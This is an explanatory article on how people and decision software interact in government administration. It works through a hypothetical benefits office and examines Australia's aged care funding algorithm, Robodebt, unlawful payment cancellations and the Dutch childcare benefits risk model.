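# Human-machine interface risks in automated decision-making: what changes when AI is added to software that already makes decisions

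## Decision software and the people who work with it

Human-machine interface risks in automated decision-making are the errors and harms that arise when people use decision software or receive its decisions. For example, a clerk may mistype an income, an official may accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one, or a claimant may get a refusal letter with no usable reasons. These problems can occur without artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have used computers to issue routine payments and bills for half a century, and agencies that now add AI often do so in offices where staff already use decision software every day.

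An automated decision system is any software, with or without AI, that makes a decision about a person or helps an official make it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds Canadian federal departments, similarly defines it as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) mapped such systems across the state and local governments of New South Wales and noted that the definition has no single accepted wording. They included software without AI because it too can multiply errors quickly.

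The software comes in several kinds, and one system may combine them. Rule-based software applies conditions written by people, such as "refuse if income exceeds the limit". A learned model usually returns a score or a category, such as a high probability of fraud. Engineers fit the model to past data, and nobody writes down the condition that separates a high score from a low one. A language model is a learned model that produces text. Agencies can use one to summarise files, answer staff questions or draft the reasons for a decision.

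The interface is everything through which a person and a system affect each other: the input fields, the displayed output, the actions the software permits and the record it keeps. The reviewer is the official who sees the system's output and may accept or change it. A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its output with a different decision. Officials and lawyers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must act before a decision takes effect.

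### Full and partial automation

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines full automation as a system making the decision about a client on its own. Partial automation is any smaller contribution, such as giving an officer information, producing an assessment that influences the officer, or making one decision in a series that leads to the final one. The guide's examples include a summary of a client's file for an officer determining eligibility, a recommendation to approve or deny a benefit, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action.

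The term "partial automation" covers an officer who reads a summary and then thinks the case through. It also covers a system that makes the final decision, even if the officer reviewing it only glances at the finished refusal. The term therefore gives very little idea of how much the person does.

Canada's directive excludes some simple software, such as a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over where the regulations clearly set that age. Such a program is still an automated decision system in the broad sense, and a wrong birth date can lead it to a wrong decision just as it can with a complicated model.

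### Half a century of administrative automation

Bannister and Connolly (2020) point out in *Administration by algorithm* that algorithmic decision-making is neither recent nor necessarily tied to AI. In 1976 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Improvements Needed In Managing Automated Decisionmaking By Computers Throughout The Federal Government* that federal computers caused more than 1.7 billion payments and other actions a year that nobody reviewed. The auditors had sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies and received details of 128 computer applications. Of these, 35 released every action without review and another 42 released between 90 and 99 per cent that way. People saw only the exceptions, such as a purchase order above a set dollar value. The 1.7 billion figure is incomplete because the agencies reported only some of their applications and the auditors left out systems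 in which a person checked every recommendation.

Australia has the longest record of official guidance on how officials work with these systems. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, reported on what were then called expert systems. Most federal departments and agencies already used some kind of rule-based decision software, according to CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, a press account of the Council's findings. McMillan (2007), in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, described a system for veterans' compensation that led staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and over 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers were now deciding 30 per cent more claims.

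The Council set out 27 principles and thought that systems that make decisions, rather than help someone make them, generally suit only matters without discretion. Agencies turned the principles into a practical guide in 2007 and have revised it since. The 2019 edition, Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, described "pre-set logical parameters" as the key feature of an automated system, which fits rule-based software well but learned models rather badly. The current edition, Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), no longer includes that sentence.

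### One claim, from form to appeal

In this hypothetical example, a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year. Its software recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a reviewer looks at every recommendation before it takes effect. Under one rule, the software recommends refusing anyone who earns more than 500 a week. A claimant who earns 380 a week applies, but a clerk types 830 by mistake.

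People have more freedom at data entry than at any later stage until the end. The claimant can correct her form and the clerk can compare the figure with her payslip, but both depend on the fields they are shown. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that narrowly worded questions can lead to a decision based on too little information, without anyone realising that more was needed. Fields that the system fills in from older records are a particular risk, because outdated data can be used in a decision without an officer examining it.

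Designers can add an edit check, which rejects incomplete or impossible entries. GAO described a US Veterans Administration system that lacked one. The system's computer was supposed to reduce payments to veterans in on-the-job training every six months. On one type of form, a code triggered the reductions. Internal auditors tested 121 of these forms and found the code missing from 22. The computer accepted the forms anyway and kept paying at the highest rate, with potential overpayments of $700,000. An edit check would have caught the missing codes, but it would not catch the 830 in the invented office, because 830 is a plausible income.

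No one handles the claim while the software processes it. The rule compares 830 with 500 and returns "refuse", as intended. People shape this stage beforehand, when they write the rules or choose the data for a learned model, and they can get it badly wrong without any AI, as Australia's Robodebt scheme for raising welfare debts showed. In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, Miller expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in public-sector automation. As Ombudsman of New South Wales, Miller deals with complaints about such mistakes. One defence is to label each rule with the section of the Act it implements, so that an official can check the rule against the law.

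In many systems, the software also determines which cases a person sees. The US Army used a special code to stop its computer from shipping radioactive items until a manager had reviewed the order. Army auditors checked 86 such items and found 29 with the wrong code. GAO reported that in one year the computer automatically filled at least 38 orders for wrongly coded items. Managers had the authority to intervene, but these orders shipped without their review. A later study found that the recipients could use the material safely.

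The reviewer in the invented office then sees the decision on a display, which may show only the word "refuse" or also the rule and the figure behind it. A learned model might add a score at this point, and a language model might add a paragraph of summary. A reviewer who sees only "income 830, limit 500" has no reason to doubt it, but one who also has the claimant's payslip open can catch the swapped digits in seconds. The reviewer can read, compare and search only what the interface makes available.

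The official reviewing the refusal might then accept it, override it, ask the claimant for evidence or pass the case to someone senior. Here too, the interface determines which of these are possible. The 2019 Australian guide described systems that lead an official through the facts and the law, "closing off irrelevant paths as they go". This saves time when the paths are irrelevant, but if an earlier entry is wrong, the system may close the path the claimant needed.

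Under full automation, no one reviews the decision at this point, but someone is still responsible for it. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), Australian legislation that authorises automated decisions must nominate a person by position or title, and it typically treats the system's decision as that person's own. The head of a department can therefore be responsible for a refusal that no human has looked at. Whether the law should regard the nominated person as the real decision-maker is a separate question.

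The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants an audit trail that users cannot alter and that records the official's reasoning wherever the decision called for judgement. Staff may still edit the statement of reasons to make it clearer. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers help needs to keep at least the software's original output and the final decision as separate records. If the final decision overwrites the original output, the agency cannot count how often reviewers changed it.

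Records also affect later decisions. McMillan observed that officers tend to believe a system's answer about, for example, the date of the last contact with a person, even when the answer comes from a data-entry error. Unless someone corrects it, the 830 will still be in the file when the claimant applies again next year.

Notice and appeal bring the claimant back into the process, and she is the only person in it who knows for certain what she earns. She can see a mistake at once if the letter gives the earnings figure, but has to guess if it gives only the outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers a printout of the outcome insufficient and asks for findings of fact, reasons and the ways to challenge the decision. Canada's directive, as it stood before amendments in June 2025, required advance notice for all but the lowest-impact decisions and, at higher levels of impact, a plain-language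 explanation with any refusal.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions (*Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*). Cyber Daily reported that only 17 per cent, or about four agencies, disclosed that they did so. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require privacy policies to describe the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people.

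Appeals are also more likely to reveal wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, because people who are wrongly paid usually have no reason to complain. Those payments can go unnoticed until an audit or a demand for repayment.

### The four results of review

An output is right if it matches what the law requires on the true facts. The refusal in the example is therefore wrong, even though the rule worked correctly. The reviewer can follow or override an output, whether it is right or wrong, so there are four possible results. Suppose the invented office's software is right on 9,000 of its 10,000 claims, and the reviewers decide as follows.

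| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output right (9,000) | 8,800 correct decisions | 200 new errors |
| Output wrong (1,000) | 700 errors go through | 300 errors corrected |

Of the two bad results, automation bias adds to the 700 and algorithm aversion adds to the 200. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The counts alone do not prove either tendency. For example, a reviewer who passes the mistaken refusal because no payslip was on the screen has followed a wrong output without bias.

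Without review, the office would make 1,000 errors. With review, it makes 900, of which 700 are software errors the reviewers left in place and 200 are right outputs they overrode. The reviewers changed 500 decisions for a net reduction of 100 errors. Because every claim is either granted or refused, review reduces errors only if reviewers override more wrong outputs than right ones. If they had overridden 300 right outputs instead of 200, the office would still make 1,000 errors.

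Experimenters use slightly different terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

People can be poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In the experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct on 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5 per cent of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides (20.8 percentage points) rejected correct advice. Overall, they followed good advice or rejected bad advice on 63.9 per cent of trials, compared with the 75 per cent they would have reached by always following the AI.

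The same data show why measuring how people respond to advice takes more than one rate. Between two versions of the interface, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but the share of incorrect advice that they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. Participants followed more advice, whether it was correct or not, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

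Agreement with the software does not show that a reviewer relied on it. *Following* in the table above means only that the reviewer's decision matched the output. A reviewer who reads the payslip, decides independently and then finds that the software agrees has not relied on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says the usual agreement measures miss this distinction. One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which over-reliance occurs only when someone starts with the right decision and changes it to follow wrong advice. The opposite failure is to keep a wrong initial decision despite correct advice. An office that shows its reviewers the output first has no initial decision to compare, so its records can fill in the table but cannot show whether reviewers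 relied on the output or just happened to agree with it.

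## How the human role fails in rule-based software

Reviewers in the fictional benefits office could override the software, but assessors in Australia's home care program cannot. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much funding an older person receives, and the law forbids the assessor who interviewed that person from choosing a different level. The software uses no language model and mostly applies conditions that people wrote. The same is true of two older Australian systems, one that raised debts against welfare recipients and one that cancelled benefits. An agency can therefore have all the problems below before it adds any AI.

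### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a long digital questionnaire about an older person's health, abilities and home life. An assessor visits or telephones the person and enters the answers. Some answers call for further clinical tests of things such as memory and mobility, and the tool contains 11 of these. Officials told a Senate inquiry that a complex assessment can take three hours and that assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

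Once every compulsory question has an answer, the assessor finalises the form and the algorithm returns a result. The person may be ineligible, qualify for the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or get one of eight funding levels in the main program, Support at Home. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category to people in Support at Home. An assessment delegate, the official who has the legal power to decide, then approves the level.

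Staff briefings in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe the funding algorithm's three layers. The first identifies what the person can do, and the second assesses how well their current help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that set someone apart from another person with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, spell out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, and an official noted in an October 2025 email that the Rules do not specify them.

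A regression equation gives each factor a numerical weight, usually estimated from past data. The third layer is therefore close to a simple learned model, although the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a rules-based algorithm. The difference hardly matters in daily use, because the same answers should produce the same level until someone revises the formula.

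Assessors can also type notes into free text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told the inquiry that the notes still help the assessor write a support plan. Suppose a man depends on his wife to lift him and she is about to have surgery. If no fixed question captures this, the assessor can write it in a note, but the note cannot change the man's funding. The assessor has made no mistake and the algorithm has worked as designed, yet the result ignores something any clinician would consider.

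### The override that disappeared before launch

Officials said that assessors could override the tool during its development, in a small 2022 trial where they practised on actors. The department also promised an override in early guidance, as Liao recounts in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new program began, the department released a revised assessment manual that limited overrides to residential care and certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. An assessor who recommends ongoing home support must accept the level the algorithm assigns.

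Officials told the Senate inquiry that "government" had made this decision. The Medical Republic dates it to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which would mean it took more than a year to appear in the assessors' manual. The department expected to be asked how anyone would know the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement, and it prepared an answer for calls to assessment organisations. The suggested reply cited the data behind the algorithm, the judgement assessors use when they fill in the tool, and the department's plans to monitor the results.

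The screen did not change to match the manual. Assessors still see an Accept button and an Override button, and the software still lets them replace one ongoing funding level with another. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* prohibits assessors from doing this and tells delegates not to approve it. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers. Here the rules prohibit an action that the interface offers, whereas managers elsewhere may discourage overrides that the rules permit.

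### The department's case

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest of the four levels then in use, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Pugh added that some people received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

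Those are serious arguments. Some regions may have frailer residents, but differences in need probably don't explain all of a gap that wide. Money for aged care is limited, so generous assessments in one place can leave less for people elsewhere. An unrestricted override could bring back the old variation if some assessors used it freely and others never did.

However, the algorithm guarantees only that the same answers produce the same result. Two assessors who judge the same woman's mobility differently can still give her different funding. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and argues that the errors compound. They might also partly cancel out, and nobody can tell which because, as Open Forum notes, there are no studies of how well the tool's results predict the services people receive or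 how they fare. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026), Sam Rae, the responsible minister, claims that the new assessment system has improved accuracy, which is also hard to assess without such studies.

The department's other main argument is that it tested the tool on a large scale. Over three months from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments with it. The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining anyone's funding. It called the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration" in its review. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough without a human making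 that decision. It understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help determine how much responsibility people kept.

The trial collected limited data on some measures. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants (under about 660 people) completed the two incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Few assessors used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to do so.

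The 22,000 trial assessments supplied material for building the algorithm. They could not show how well the finished version worked, because it did not yet exist. Liao reports that officials conceded at a Senate hearing that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout, and Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, adds that there was no consultation on the final version. The department can therefore cite the trial assessments truthfully even though its critics are right that nobody trialled the algorithm.

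### What the requests for review reveal

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Liao counted 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year under the old system. A larger caseload may explain part of the increase. Rae told Aged Care Insite that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, and the department has cited more than 200,000 for all of 2024–25. Even a doubled caseload would not produce nearly six times as many requests, although people may also have complained more because the program was new.

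By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the requests, with these outcomes.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in Liao's figures | 65 |

The success rate depends heavily on which requests one counts. The department changed the decision in 22 per cent of all finalised requests, but in 59 per cent of those where it either changed or affirmed the decision. An earlier count that officials gave to the Senate inquiry was lower, at 13 per cent (24 changes in 181 finalised reviews).

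These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate. Fewer than four people asked for a review per 1,000 assessments, and they were presumably more likely than others to have a bad result. But many people with a bad result will not have asked, some because they were too ill and others because they did not know the level was wrong, especially if they could not see how the algorithm had reached it. The counts also don't show whether a changed decision resulted from a wrong answer on the form or from a formula that undervalued correct answers.

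### Blame without control

That last distinction became the centre of the dispute. In early 2026, as complaints spread to the national press, a department spokesperson said that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" in the tool first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to blame assessors for any bad result. The spokesperson had not quite said so, but Pugh made a similar point when he told the inquiry that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the output can be entirely wrong even when the assessor's input is right.

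A wrong level can come from an assessor's recording error or from a flaw in the algorithm or its questions, and the older person can't tell which from the result. For example, a woman who can dress herself only if her daughter lays out her clothes might get a surprisingly low level. If the assessor recorded that she dresses without help, correcting the answer and running the algorithm again may fix the result. If the assessor recorded everything correctly and the level is still too low, the fault lies in the questions or the formula, and the assessor can't fix it by being more careful.

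The interface makes the first kind of error, a wrong answer, much easier to attribute to a person. At the bottom of every page, the assessor must tick a box to confirm that the information is correct. This includes answers the assessor chose to carry over from an earlier screening or assessment, which may be out of date. An investigator can therefore trace a wrong answer to the person who confirmed it. No assessor or delegate confirms that the formula is right in an individual case. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, officials could not tell them.

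When David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson of the department answered that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. She described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person. That is a coherent job, and it is fair to hold assessors responsible for doing it badly, but not for a funding level they have no lawful way to change. Yet the assessor meets the family, and the notice goes out as the delegate's decision.

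Until mid-2026, assessors could not easily correct even their own answers, because finalising the form locked it. A delegate who found an error after the decision had to request a correction within 42 days. From 29 June, a delegate could send the form back before deciding, so the assessor could amend it and rerun the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes the aged care researcher Kathy Eagar, who called the change "a potential workaround" that spared the department from admitting a problem.

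The change deals with typing errors and omissions. Delegates can also see the original and revised results side by side, so the department could now count how often a corrected answer changes the level. But because staff can edit the answers and not the result, an assessor who is sure that the level is wrong has a reason to adjust the answers until a better level appears. The older person might then get the right funding, but the false record would mislead the next assessor and hide the fault in the formula from anyone who later studied the data.

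### The push to restore the override

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. That month, two commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review in the Australian Human Rights Commission's statement *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Political pressure grew as individual cases became public. SBS News's *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the system had rated one man a low priority before he died, and that the government had begun a rapid review. His death cannot show that a higher priority would have saved him, but it explains why the argument moved beyond specialists so quickly.

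The government made a series of concessions. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to identify their cases as urgent. It later added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Staff on that pathway can change the algorithm's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Critics were unimpressed (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026).

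Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a Senate bill that would go further. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. Decision notices would have to explain the tool's part in the decision, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could demand a reassessment. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

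The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main concerns were that assessors had no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not find out how answers produced results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt. One was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and tell people how to have a decision reviewed. The other was to create a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

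The department knew about the first of these recommendations before launch. In the October 2025 email, its official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm nearly a year later, on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that experts could use the information to reproduce people's results, and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a formula can be simple enough for anyone with the right training to check, but people outside the department cannot check it while the department withholds the details.

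The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that a wrong result from the algorithm can go uncorrected, but the Ombudsman did not test whether results were clinically right or establish how often people received a wrong one. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. Nobody has measured whether delegates with that power would replace more wrong levels than right ones. The old system, under which top-level packages reached 60 per cent in some places, is a reason for some doubt, but hardly a reason to leave every wrong level in place.

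The department merely noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms and intends to publish that review in the first half of 2027.

The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee agreed with the Ombudsman in November. It had been examining the whole program for a year, with a remit that ranged from prices to the effect on hospitals (Parliament of Australia, *Support at Home Program*). Its interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News's *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law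 changed immediately and blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care.

The tool cannot be the only cause of delay. In October 2025, the month before the override disappeared, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, rising prices and the structure of co-payments. An override would let assessors correct funding levels, but it would not help people who are still waiting for an assessment.

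### Robodebt

Peter Willcocks, a member of a government advisory panel on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. The government introduced that scheme in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments and largely abandoned it in late 2019. The human role is similar in both, but the Aged Care Rules require the use of the algorithm's funding levels, whereas Robodebt's debts had no proper legal basis.

Robodebt compared the income that people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The software spread that total evenly across the period. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software would divide the A$26,000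 over all 26 fortnights, count A$1,000 as income in each fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt that the student did not owe.

In that example, the student and the employer both reported accurate figures and the division is correct, so a clerk checking the entries would find no mistakes. Someone needed to ask when the student had worked, but the scheme had largely removed that step. Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll details. Under Robodebt, the recipient got a letter and had to confirm or correct the income, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If the recipient did not reply or could not find the payslips, the averaged figure stood.

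The scheme moved checking from staff, who had legal powers to obtain records, to people who often lacked the records and did not know how the software had calculated the debt. Recipients later complained to the Ombudsman about poor communication, missing records and slow reassessments. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

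External review did not stop the scheme either. The Royal Commission's report, which the Tasmanian Times published as *Report* (2023), found that several institutions had failed to hinder it. They included the privacy regulator, the appeals tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which later investigated the aged care tool.

### Cancellations after the law had changed

Software can also become wrong when the law changes and nobody updates it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to complete certain activities to keep their income support, and a largely automated system applies the penalties. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to give officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, for over two years nobody updated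 the system to reflect the change, and it kept cancelling payments.

In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published its investigation report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful, as Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, had itself developed the legal change, so unfamiliarity with the new law could not have caused the failure.

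Counting wrong outputs is a poor way to measure this kind of failure. Some of the job seekers might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. The cancellations were still unlawful, because the law now required a judgement and the automated process left no room for one. An auditor who compared the software with its original specification would have found no errors.

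Unlike the compliance system, which withheld a choice that the law had granted, the aged care tool offers assessors a choice that the law has taken away. The compliance system's mismatch is more dangerous because an agency can use a manual to tell staff not to press a button, but not to give them a step that the software skips. Labelling each rule with its section of the Act would help with the aged care tool too, because the agency could then search for every rule that depends on an amended section.

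The Ombudsman published a second report on the cancellations in December 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that applied to it and noted that it shared responsibility for some of them with Services Australia (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). One agency wrote the policy and another made the payments, so an official at either could easily have assumed that updating the software was the other's job.

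## What changes when AI is added

The aged care tool's failure, Robodebt and the unlawful cancellations all happened without a language model. To see what AI adds, suppose the fictional benefits office starts with only its rule-based software, or rules engine, then adds a learned model that scores claims for risk, and finally a language model that summarises each file and drafts the reasons for the decision.

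With the rules engine alone, the reviewer can check the mistaken refusal against the payslip and the Act. If she corrects the income to 380 and runs the claim again, the engine grants it. A wrong rule does more damage than a wrong figure because it affects every claim it applies to, but this also makes the affected claims easier to find. If the legal limit rose to 550 last July and nobody updated the software, the office can list everyone it has refused since then with an income between 500 and 550.

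Like the aged care algorithm, the engine does not use evidence that has no field, such as an employer's letter confirming that a claimant's overtime has ended. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) relays older complaints that the true-or-false logic of expert systems fits real life poorly and that experts need a lot of time and money to supply the rules. Machine learning avoids the second problem by using examples instead of rules supplied by experts.

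### Adding a risk score

Engineers train the office's new model on several thousand past claims that staff marked as correct or incorrect. The model learns which features were more common among the incorrect claims and gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1. The rules engine still works out what each claimant is entitled to, and the score determines which claims a person sees. Reviewers now examine the 1,000 highest-scoring claims each year, and the decisions on the other 9,000 take effect without review.

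Using AI scores to choose which claims staff review can be a sensible way to use scarce staff. Suppose a rules engine is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 claims. A random 1,000 claims would contain about 100 errors. If the 1,000 highest-scoring claims contain 400, reviewers have four times as many errors to find for the same work. But the other 600 errors are in claims that nobody opens, so even a perfect reviewer can't correct them.

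The woman with the mistyped income may well be one of the 600. If the engineers trained the model to find overpayments, her claim will probably get a low score, because the office pays nothing on a refused claim. The model could predict overpayments accurately and still leave her worse off than before, when a reviewer looked at every refusal. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls what a model predicts its target variable, and warns that the choice of target can disadvantage a group. For example, an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who can only afford to live far from work.

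The reviewer of a flagged claim might see a score of 0.87, the features that raised it, or just the claim. She can still check the payslip, but she can't tell from the file whether 0.87 is right. To find out whether the scores are accurate, the office has to count the errors in a random sample of claims the model did not flag, as well as in the flagged ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

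The Netherlands ran a similar arrangement from April 2013 to November 2019. The agency now called Dienst Toeslagen, then part of the tax administration, calculated benefits with a rules engine built from the legislation. For rent and childcare benefits, it added a learned model called the risk classification model. The Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

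Each month the rules engine prepared draft decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. The model then scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained mistakes. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring drafts before payment, and the agency based the number of checks on how many staff were available. An application could therefore be reviewed in a quiet month when one with the same score would not be reviewed in a busy month.

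The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reports in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that staff received the 100 childcare applications with the highest scores each month. The number must often have been higher, because the agency selected about 26,000 applications over the whole period, or more than 300 a month. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the agency automatically approved applications with low scores.

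The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, they included income, whether the applicant had a partner, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. One indicator for rent benefit was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round number suggested that the applicant had not copied it from the contract.

The reviewers did not know a case's score or why the model had selected it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the agency wrongly cut benefits when documents did not arrive or when its own staff failed to record them properly. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. Amnesty International describes selection as suspending payments, but according to the ministry,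 people already receiving a benefit kept the old amount while the agency held back the increase they had requested.

Hiding the score keeps reviewers from being swayed by whether it is 0.81 or 0.99. However, they presumably knew that the cases in this queue were supposed to be risky. Without knowing why a case was selected, they could not ask a parent about the one detail that looked odd, or tell the data specialists that an indicator kept selecting people who had done nothing wrong. In 2021, the agency tried its proposed replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. This system gave reviewers the reason to pass on to the claimant. It selected cases using fixed signs of confusion, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Nobody fitted its limits to past cases, so the agency had in effect gone back to written rules.

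### What the Dutch investigations found

In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for privacy violations in the wider childcare benefits scandal, Nextens reported. The finance ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* then compared the people the model had selected with everyone receiving the same benefit. These are its averages for childcare benefit.

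| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |

The ministry attributed part of the pattern to the benefit itself, because people on low incomes receive the largest payments and so risk the largest repayments. That is a fair point about income, but it doesn't justify counting citizenship against people. In its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), the ministry concluded that the agency should not have used the model in this form.

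Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications and that staff then reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. This percentage does not measure the model's accuracy, because until the end of 2019 the agency applied the law so strictly that staff could stop and reclaim a childcare benefit if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Some of the cuts were also mistakes.

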